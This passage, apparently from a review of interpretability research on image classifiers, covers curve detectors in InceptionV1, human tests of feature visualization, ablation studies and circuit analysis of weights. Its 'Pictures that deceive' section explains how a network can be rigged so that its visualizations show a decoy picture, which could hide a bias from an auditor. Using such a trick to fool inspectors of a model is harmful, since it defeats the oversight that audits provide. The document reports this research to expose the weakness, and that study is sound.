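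One of the researchers then labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves at a conflicting angle and images without a curve. The patches came in equal numbers from each range of activation, so that rare strong responses were well represented. Nearly all the patches with high activations were curves, but many with low activations were not. Closer inspection showed that some of these contained faint curves he had missed.

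The weak activations are the hardest part of the evidence to interpret. Strong responses are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation occurs, and most of the patches labelled as curves appear to produce a weak response or none. Some of this is probably labelling error. So many patches barely excite the neuron that if a person mislabelled even a few per cent of them as curves, the mistakes would outnumber the genuine curves. The team therefore did not estimate what share of all curves the neuron detects.

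Researchers studying a proposed curve detector multiplied each activation level by its frequency to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. An activation of 50 that occurs once then counts as much as 50 activations of 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. That supports the name "curve detector", but the team had to attribute the other 45% to labelling errors or to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. Someone who doubted that the neuron has a single function could reasonably object to that attribution.

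Tuning curves gave cleaner results. The team rotated photographs that excited one of the ten neurons and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's response peaked at a particular angle and fell on either side, and as one neuron became inactive, the next became active. Together the ten cover nearly every angle, and other neurons that respond to curves at two different angles help fill the few gaps.

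For finer control, the team drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and filling in the shape or changing its colour made little difference. Tight curves contain lines in more directions than gentle ones, so, as expected, they activated each neuron over a wider range of angles. Straight lines produced a partial response over a narrow range of angles.

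This suggested that the neurons might respond to any shape with a suitable direction. To test this, the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner, then rounded the corner in stages, and the activation rose at each stage. They also found that barely visible changes in angle or radius could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons are less robust than a designer would want.

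Drawings can also mislead. In the next layer, 4a, one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves when tested with artificial curves, but it also responded confusingly to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Each method caught mistakes that another would have missed, and the case for the ten curve detectors rests on the agreement between methods. How the network computes them is a separate question that depends on the weights.

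### Whether the pictures help people predict a response

Researchers have spent months studying only a few neurons. They usually look at a page of photographs and synthesized images and conclude that they know what a neuron does. If they are right, they should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image.

Borowski and colleagues tested this with InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesized images and 92% of the time when they were photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered several seconds faster. Without any examples, they did little better than chance.

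A second experiment, with 23 people, had a similar result. Participants who knew about image networks did no better than the others. Neurons that earlier researchers had chosen as especially clear were not significantly easier for participants than randomly chosen ones, which is evidence against the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative. When participants saw only one strongly activating example, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesized images.

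The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the neuron's range of responses, which made the task as easy as possible.

Synthesized images might still be better for isolating the cause of a response, such as the feathers rather than the whole bird. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a neuron and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels hidden. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose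 the copy that activated the neuron more.

The experiment recruited 323 people online, and 50 in each of five groups passed the checks for attention. Chance was again 50%.

| What participants saw first | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Synthesized images | about 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesized images | 66% to 67% |

People scored 60% without examples, using only the covered photographs, so the examples added about seven percentage points. A simple rule, choosing the copy where the main object was less hidden, scored 63%. Synthesized images had no significant advantage over photographs. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the public, so inattention does not explain the result. The square was crude, however, and may have been too large to separate a feather from a beak.

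### Newer and larger networks

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret than InceptionV1, since having more neurons could let each specialise in one thing. They studied nine networks, which had between 6.8 million weights (InceptionV1) and 89 million and were trained on between one million and 400 million images. They used Borowski and colleagues' task and 767 randomly chosen neurons. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

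With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. Synthesized images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them. The researchers did not use synthesized images for vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches, because they found no sound way to make the images legible.

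The 80% accuracy also depended on using easy test images. For two networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthesized ones. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the neuron more than about 99% of images do, so people's understanding of a neuron did not extend far below its strongest activations.

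*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program chooses the new photograph that looks more like the strongly activating examples and less like the weakly activating ones. Its scores for individual neurons correlated with human accuracy at 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allowed. The researchers then used the program to pick neurons that should be especially easy or hard for people, and results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

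The researchers applied the program to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 scored as the easiest network to interpret. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. During one network's training, the score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the images, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that training first produces detectors for simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Wider layers scored higher, which fits the idea that neurons specialise more when there are more of them.

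Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task behind all these comparisons. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which give almost no information about what it detects. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently because people could use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers.

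The correction reverses the ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the 2023 study and the transformer 80%, but ResNet-50 was only 23 points above its own baseline, while the transformer was about 27 above. Small differences between networks in the earlier studies therefore mean little. The automated score follows the same procedure, so it may have the same flaw. The flaw casts much less doubt on the drop to near chance on harder images, since an inflated baseline would make people's understanding look better than it was.

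Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out wrong answers. The tasks tested features that were combinations of neurons, extracted by a second network. For each feature, participants saw a synthesized image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people to features from six vision transformers. Two of the transformers were trained in the ordinary way on labelled images. The other four were "foundation models", which learn from very large collections of images, with or without captions, and serve many purposes.

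| Network | Training | Clicking score (chance is 50) | Confidence in descriptions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the ordinary network of the same size. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score, so a feature can seem clear to people who have misunderstood it. Scores were higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas. Colin and colleagues found no significant relation between these scores and image classification accuracy, but six networks are too few to rule one out. The study of 835 networks did find a relation.

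### Pictures that deceive

People might do poorly with synthesized images because the images are hard to read. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the images might also be wrong. They altered InceptionV1 so that feature visualization produced whatever picture they wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while the network still classified photographs almost as before.

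Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that synthesizing an image to activate a neuron would produce a picture they had chosen. Their method relies on synthesized images looking nothing like photographs at any stage of the search. They trained a small classifier to tell the two apart, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and built it into the network. They then gave a neuron two possible inputs, the original computation and a decoy filter containing the chosen picture. Each input passed through a gate that could subtract a very large constant from it, after which a ReLU set the negative result to zero. When the classifier detected a photograph, the gates shut off the decoy, and when it detected a synthesized image, they shut off the original computation. Gradient ascent therefore moved the synthesized image towards the chosen picture. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

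Another version needed no classifier. Synthesized images usually activate neurons far more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest level recorded for natural images. With these filters, all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 had almost the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Nobody altered InceptionV1 before Olah's team studied it, so these tricks do not cast doubt on the curve detectors. They matter when an inspector examines a network that someone else supplied. For example, a company could use them to hide a bias from an auditor by making the relevant neurons look harmless.

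Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar split in the unaltered InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. If a synthesized crocodile excites the crocodile neuron for the same reasons as a photograph of a crocodile, the two images should activate similar neurons in earlier layers. They measured how closely the activations agreed in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the agreement between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different categories.

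For roughly the first two thirds of the network, the agreement was close to 0. In many of those layers, the activations for a synthesized crocodile were no more similar to those for photographs of crocodiles than to those for photographs of flowers or pizza. Agreement rose only in the last third. A synthesized image can therefore activate the right neuron through unusual activity in earlier layers, which makes it a poor guide to how the network recognises crocodiles in photographs. However, the experiment tested neurons at the far end of the network, not the curve detectors. Those are only a few layers from the pixels, so there is less opportunity for the processing of synthesized images and photographs to differ.

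### What the highest point of a function reveals

A mathematical problem underlies these experiments. A neuron's activation is a function of the image. Feature visualization finds, at best, the image where that function is highest, and researchers often find the lowest point as well. Geirhos and colleagues proved that these two points guarantee little about the rest of the function.

Suppose a function f takes an image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and gives an activation between 0 and 1. An observer learns the minimum and maximum values of f and the images that produce them, and has to predict f for any other image. The observer can always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum, and will never be wrong by more than half the range.

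The theorem states that no strategy has a better guarantee. For any function f and any way of predicting from the two points, another function of the same type has the same minimum and maximum but makes the prediction wrong by at least half the range at some image. A second theorem shows that the observer cannot even reliably tell whether a new image's activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

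The inputs that produce a neuron's highest and lowest activations don't determine how it responds to inputs in between. Suppose the input is a single pixel, and the activation is 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. One function might stay near 0 until the pixel is almost white and then rise sharply. Another might rise sharply as soon as the pixel is slightly grey and then slowly approach 1. For a mid-grey pixel, the activation is near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second, but both functions have the same highest and lowest points.

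The result holds for neural networks in general, for trained networks, and for piecewise linear functions, such as those that ReLUs produce. It also holds for functions that only rise as their inputs rise. Prediction becomes possible if the function is constant or is a linear function of a single input. An observer can also tell which extreme a new image is closer to if they know that the activation changes only very gradually from one image to the next.

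The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The observer knows only the two extreme points, and the guarantee must hold for every possible image and every function of the given type, including functions that training might never produce. Real observers know more, and Borowski and colleagues' participants were right 82% of the time with synthesized images, in a task that amounts to telling which extreme a photograph is closer to. This does not contradict the theorem, because they saw nine examples of each kind and faced only the easiest photographs. The fall to near chance on slightly harder photographs is the sort of failure the theorem allows for.

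Olah's team had already acknowledged much of this in their 2020 work on curve detectors, noting that a neuron might behave quite differently below its maximum activation and that there is no substitute for looking at its responses to real images. They defended feature visualization as a way to show what causes a neuron to activate, because a synthesized image contains a curve only if the curve raises the activation, while a photograph may contain a clock by coincidence. They also used other tests, such as tuning curves and hand-labelled photographs, and argued that a serious mistake is unlikely when all the tests agree.

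That is a good defence of the ten curve detectors, which have had all those tests, but it does not apply to the many neurons that researchers have named from a page of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues do not dismiss the technique either, and suggest building networks whose neurons behave more simply. In preliminary evidence for this idea, people found neurons easier to interpret when the first steps of gradient ascent followed a straighter path, although the correlation between the bend in the path and people's scores was a modest −0.36.

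A complete record of a neuron's responses would still not show how the rest of the network uses them. Geirhos and colleagues found 156 neurons in an ordinary ResNet-50 that were inactive for every training image, yet whose visualizations looked as meaningful as any others. They found no such inactive neurons in InceptionV1. The researchers also describe a network that Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to infer a surface's shape from its shading. Some of its units looked like edge detectors, but their outgoing connections showed that they signalled whether the surface bulged outwards or curved inwards.

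## Switching neurons off to see what depends on them

Researchers ablate a neuron to find out whether a network uses it. They usually fix its activation at zero for every input and run the network again with all the other weights unchanged. In a convolutional network, this sets the neuron's whole grid of activations to zero.

A neuron that responds to snow might be active in every picture of a ski resort without affecting how the network classifies any of them. Recordings alone can't rule that out, but a drop in accuracy after ablation would. Ablation still doesn't explain how the neuron computes its response. Deleting the three-by-three edge filter described earlier, for example, would show which later results depend on it but nothing about its nine weights.

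### Selective neurons that seemed not to matter

The DeepMind deletion experiments mentioned earlier come from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They wanted to know whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter more than others. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron they calculated a score for class selectivity:

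```
selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r)
```

Here m is the neuron's average activation for the category that excites it most, and r is its average for all the other categories. A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2), or 0.5. A neuron that is active for only one category scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. If selective neurons mattered more, selectivity would correlate strongly with the rise in error. The correlation was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective neuron tended to do less harm. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for DeepMind's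 website, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

Morcos and colleagues also removed neurons in growing numbers. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy on their training images much faster than networks trained on true labels. The researchers reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network depends on. Networks trained on true labels also differed in how well they withstood deletion. Among 200 with the same design and training images, the five that did best on new images withstood it better than the five that did worst. Across 192 trained with various settings, resistance to deletion and accuracy on new images had a correlation of 0.914.

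Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons, or synthesizing their preferred images, "may be misleading". That would count against much of the evidence from feature visualization, but they measured selectivity for categories and noted that they had not tested selectivity for features. Dogs, cars and aeroplanes all have edges, so an edge detector would usually score as unselective. Their results suggest that such general-purpose neurons matter at least as much as "cat neurons".

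### Damage that an average hides

Removing a neuron can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on a few categories while barely changing its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed neurons from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. One neuron in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. Since the 365 categories had equal numbers of test images, a 50-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or about 0.14 points.

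For more than half the neurons in that layer, removing just that neuron lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points. The worst of 365 results is bound to look bad, so the researchers also removed random mixtures of neurons for comparison, and the worst-hit category suffered less. They confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing selective neurons did less damage to overall accuracy, but it did more damage to the worst-hit category. A simple program used a neuron's selectivity to guess which of the 365 categories would suffer most from the neuron's removal, and it was right about 38% of the time on networks it had not seen.

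Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found the same split in ImageNet classifiers. They examined 597 selective neurons whose removal slightly improved AlexNet's overall performance. Removing one typically made the network worse at the category that neuron was selective for and better at the rest. When they deleted many neurons at once, the network performed best if the remaining neurons included both selective and unselective ones.

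Removing a few neurons together can nearly destroy a network's ability to recognise one category. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network that classifies scenes. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places, then removed them in groups.

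| Neurons removed | Ski resort or not (chance is 50%) | All 365 categories (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

With only 20 neurons left in that layer, the network could still recognise ski resorts fairly well, but almost no other category. Results were similar for the other categories. On average, removing a category's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that category to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by 3.6 points.

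The four most important neurons for recognising ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, according to their Network Dissection labels. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* that removing the snow detector alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on different ones, which guards against picking neurons that only seemed important by luck. They also ranked the neurons without using the labels, so the match between the labels and what ski resorts look like is good evidence that the network recognises them partly by their snow and mountains, though it doesn't explain how the network recognises snow.

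### Removing trees from a picture

Bau and colleagues also experimented on a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. In such a network, a "tree neuron" acts before the picture exists, so it helps draw trees rather than detect them.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, researchers found the 20 neurons in one layer whose activity best matched the position of trees in the finished pictures. Switching them off removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings remained, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. This shows that these neurons help draw trees in particular. But nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must help draw trees too.

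The researchers also forced neurons on. Activating 20 "door" neurons at a spot on a building usually produced a door of a suitable size and style, especially where there had been a window. Activating the same neurons in the sky or on a tree produced almost nothing. The neurons can cause a door to appear, but only when the rest of the network's activity allows it, so a full account of how the network draws doors would have to include that activity.

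### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective neurons, because it damages a network that learned to rely on whatever neurons it had. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They added a second term to the classification error that training normally reduces:

```
quantity to reduce = classification error − α × average selectivity
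```

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on new images from 51.57% to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested. In the ResNet-18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

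The penalty might cause a network to spread its selectivity across combinations of neurons instead of losing it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these became less selective too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed. Information about categories was apparently still easy to extract in those layers, just before the network assigned a category.

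Facebook AI (2020), where Leavitt and Morcos worked, compared studying selective neurons to studying a car's exhaust to learn what propels it. It also reported that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but easier to fool with deliberately altered images. The exhaust comparison goes too far, because Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can classify images well with far less selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective neurons it has. Bau and colleagues' ski-resort results are strong evidence that an ordinary network does use them.

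### How much of the dispute is real

Most of the apparent conflict between these results arises because the studies measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured damage to overall performance, Zhou and colleagues measured damage to performance on single categories, and Leavitt and Morcos measured how well a network performs if its neurons never become very selective. The same network could easily produce all three results.

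There is still some disagreement about whether selectivity predicts a neuron's overall importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, argued that the answer depends on whether researchers compare neurons within a layer or across layers. Suppose that two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, respectively. Suppose also that two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and that removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four, higher selectivity is generally associated with a smaller loss of accuracy, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

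Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in small networks without convolution. Individual early neurons carried little information about the category, but later layers depended on them. Many later neurons, by contrast, were informative and redundant. When the researchers ranked neurons within each layer and removed them in groups, the selective and informative ones were generally more important.

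This can't be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also checked each layer separately and found no such benefit in their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with batch normalization, so it may account for some of the difference.

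The most relevant experiment for edge detectors is Ukita's from 2018, which measured how selective neurons are for the angle of an edge rather than for a category. According to Leavitt and Morcos, and to Amjad and colleagues, removing early-layer neurons that strongly prefer one angle hurt classification more than removing early-layer neurons that don't. Removing neurons from deeper layers had little effect. The network therefore appears to use its early orientation detectors.

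*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a 2020 workshop paper by Morcos and Leavitt, suggests a stricter test. If single curve detectors matter, removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the drop should be larger for neurons that are more selective for curves. If the network relies more on curve information spread over many neurons, removing the combination of neurons that best represents curves should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron. Such a test would link a feature to errors on a particular kind of image, which a drop in average accuracy cannot do.

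A neuron's weights may be a better guide to its importance than its selectivity. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of methods shared with neuroscience, describes a finding by Zhou and colleagues that the total size of a neuron's weights, ignoring their signs, predicted both the overall loss from removing it and the loss in the worst-hit category.

### Spare copies and unnatural values

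A neuron can be useful and still seem unimportant when researchers remove it alone. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, each adds 3 to a later neuron's input, and the later neuron responds whenever its input exceeds 2. Removing either one leaves an input of 3, so the later neuron stops responding only when both are removed. In one layer of a network that Amjad and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 100 informative neurons were enough for full performance, but the researchers had to remove about 250 before the network lost its ability to classify.

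Two neurons can also carry information only as a pair. For example, an image might belong to category A when exactly one of two neurons is active, and to category B when both or neither are. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is active for half of the images in either category, so it looks irrelevant when recorded alone. Amjad and colleagues use this case to show the limits of scoring neurons individually. Ablation would reveal that both neurons matter, because removing either one would reduce the network to guessing.

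Compensation works differently in artificial networks and in brains. In an ordinary feed-forward image classifier with fixed weights, the other neurons in the same layer cannot react to a deletion, because their inputs have not changed. But training can prepare a network for damage or help it recover afterwards. Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half the neurons in its fifth convolutional layer at each step. Information about each category spread out over that layer, so removing one neuron did much less harm to any category. Neurons in the fourth layer became more important to particular categories. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that further training could bring a network back to within four percentage points of its original performance after it lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers. A neuron's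 measured importance therefore depends partly on how the network was trained and whether it has had a chance to adapt.

The value that replaces the neuron's activation also matters. If a neuron is normally active at around 5 for every image, setting it to zero removes information but also gives later neurons an input they never normally receive. The neuron's average activation can be unnatural too. A neuron that is silent for 90% of images and has an activation of 10 for the rest averages 1, a value it never takes. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with the average did significantly more damage than replacing them with zero. Amjad and colleagues found the average slightly less damaging in a few cases. Because either replacement can be unnatural, a result that holds with both is more convincing.

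### A microprocessor with a known answer

Nobody can fully explain a large image network, so there is no complete explanation to check conclusions from ablation against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested methods from neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand fully, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari video game console used a nearly identical version. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections, which produced a simulation accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

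Jonas and Kording damaged one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for only two games, and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors on the chip.) A neuroscientist who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that the transistors needed only for *Donkey Kong* were specialized for that game.

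The chip's transistors make up general-purpose parts, such as circuits for adding numbers and registers for storing them, and none is dedicated to a single game. One transistor might help to carry a digit during addition, and perhaps only *Donkey Kong* needs to carry a digit at that position before its first frame appears. Damaging the transistor would then stop only that game, although the transistor's function has nothing to do with *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game might need it as well. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, but not what those transistors do.

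Other standard analyses also found real patterns without explaining the chip. Some transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results of calculations, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. One standard of understanding that Jonas and Kording discuss is describing a part's inputs, operation and outputs well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. None of their analyses met this standard, which is close to that of rebuilding a feature detector by hand.

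Removing the bed neuron from an image network hurt recognition of youth hostels most, but calling it a "youth hostel neuron" would repeat the mistake of naming a transistor after *Donkey Kong*. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by looking at the photographs that activated the neuron and finding that they showed beds. But the chip's tuning curves were misleading too, so there is reason for caution even when recordings and ablation seem to agree.

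In other ways, image networks are easier to study. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording thought their damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as one addition. Researchers can come closer to this with an image network by choosing every input and measuring the damage separately for hundreds of categories, or for images that differ in one feature.

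The two systems also respond very differently to damage. About 44% of the chip's transistors were individually essential to all three games, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that removing any one neuron from the AlexNet layers they tested lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Engineers designed the chip with little duplication, while training often produces neurons with overlapping roles. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains, and the same caution applies to trained networks. Their experiment shows that deleting every part one at a time can leave the mechanism unexplained, but it doesn't show that ablation must fail on an image classifier.

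Jonas and Kording, in "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", had the chip's full wiring diagram, but analyzing the connections did not explain how the chip worked either. They suggest that better theories would have helped most, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched the wiring for one.

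## Reading the weights that build edges, lines and curves

Olah's team at OpenAI had a fair idea of what to look for when they began reading InceptionV1's weights. Neuroscientists had described edge detectors decades earlier, other networks had them in their first layers, and a curve detector could plausibly be built from short edges. The team could therefore check whether the connections were arranged that way. Distill, an online journal, published the results as a series of articles in 2020 and 2021 and asked readers to treat them as "early stage exploratory research". The articles are still the strongest evidence that people can explain a feature beyond the first layer as well as locate it.

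*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the 1,056 neurons in the network's first five layers into families of similar detectors.

| Layer | Neurons | Some of what they detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Edges at particular angles, contrasts between colours |
| 2 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is brighter |
| 3 | 192 | Lines, corners, tiny curves, textures |
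| 4 (called 3a) | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, changes in fine detail, the absence of colour |
| 5 (called 3b) | 480 | Cleaner curves, spirals, boundaries of objects, parted fur, very small heads |

The researchers spent months on a few of these neurons and only minutes on many others. They suspect some of the families are real groupings and describe others as convenient categories.

### Edges with either side bright

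Most first-layer neurons are either Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at one angle, or colour-contrast detectors, which respond to one colour beside its opposite. InceptionV1's filters look messier than those of other networks. Olah and colleagues suspect that training adjusted the early layers poorly, because the network predates techniques such as batch normalization. A later version trained with batch normalization has cleaner filters.

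Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite signs. Like the three-by-three filter worked through earlier, each one misses reversed edges, which its partner detects. A second-layer neuron that adds the two activations, with a weight of 1 for each, computes

```
ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) = |s|
```

where s is the first filter's weighted sum. For the three-by-three filter, the result is 3 whichever side of the edge is bright, and 0 for an even patch. The Toronto lecture slides produced the same effect by taking an absolute value, and InceptionV1 learned to produce it with two neurons and an addition.

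Olah and colleagues call second-layer neurons of this type complex Gabors, after the complex cells of the visual cortex. Several Gabor filters at similar angles excite each one, including pairs with opposite signs, so it also tolerates small shifts in the edge's position. Lines at right angles to the preferred edge inhibit it. These connections are easy to check because the second layer takes input from one position at a time, so a single weight connects each first-layer neuron to each second-layer neuron. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a similar sum for complex cells without having such weights to check.

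### From edges to lines and small curves

Third-layer neurons can combine edges from neighbouring positions, because each connection from the second layer has a three-by-three grid of weights. About a quarter of the 192 neurons detect lines by adding up edges that share an angle and lie in a row. A contrast between the colours above and below a horizontal line also excites the detector for that line, whatever the two colours are, while a contrast between left and right inhibits it.

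Neurons with the same inputs can detect different shapes if their weights are arranged differently. For example, one neuron that detects tiny circles and another that detects lines spreading out from a point both take their input from early edge detectors. The circle detector has positive weights for edges at right angles to the direction outward from the centre of its window, while the other neuron has positive weights for edges that run along that direction. The two neurons differ only in their weights, and a person can tell from the weights which is which.

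The earliest curve detectors are also in the third layer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds. Some neurons respond to several curves nested inside one another, which may help later neurons tolerate curves of different sizes. Others, called combed edges, respond to a long line with shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles. Both kinds also respond weakly to a curve facing the opposite way, a response called an echo. The fourth layer has curve detectors much like the ten final ones in the fifth layer, except that they still have echoes.

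Combed edge detectors help build the later curve detectors, which partly explains the teeth along the curve in the synthesized images. The purpose of the teeth is not clear from the wiring, but Cammarata and colleagues suggest they may simply be a by-product of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

### How a curve detector adds up its inputs

The ten curve detectors in the fifth layer get most of their input from fourth-layer neurons that detect lines and simpler curves. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each curve detector. Olah and colleagues show some of these grids in *Zoom In*. When an earlier and a later curve detector prefer the same angle, the large positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence that the image contains a short piece running in the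 right direction at each point along its curve.

If the two neurons prefer opposite directions, the weights along the curve are negative. This inhibition is a likely reason for the missing echoes, since a curve facing the wrong way lowers the total. If the two neurons prefer slightly different angles, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where the angles agree better.

A much smaller arch detector shows how the arithmetic works. This neuron's inputs are three line detectors, each applied at three neighbouring positions. The weights below are illustrative and do not come from InceptionV1.

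| Input | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line rising to the right | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Flat line | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Line falling to the right | −2 | −1 | 2 |

An arch rises on the left, is flat in the middle and falls on the right. Each line detector's activation is 1 where its line is present and 0 elsewhere. The neuron adds its weighted inputs and a constant of −1, then applies a ReLU.

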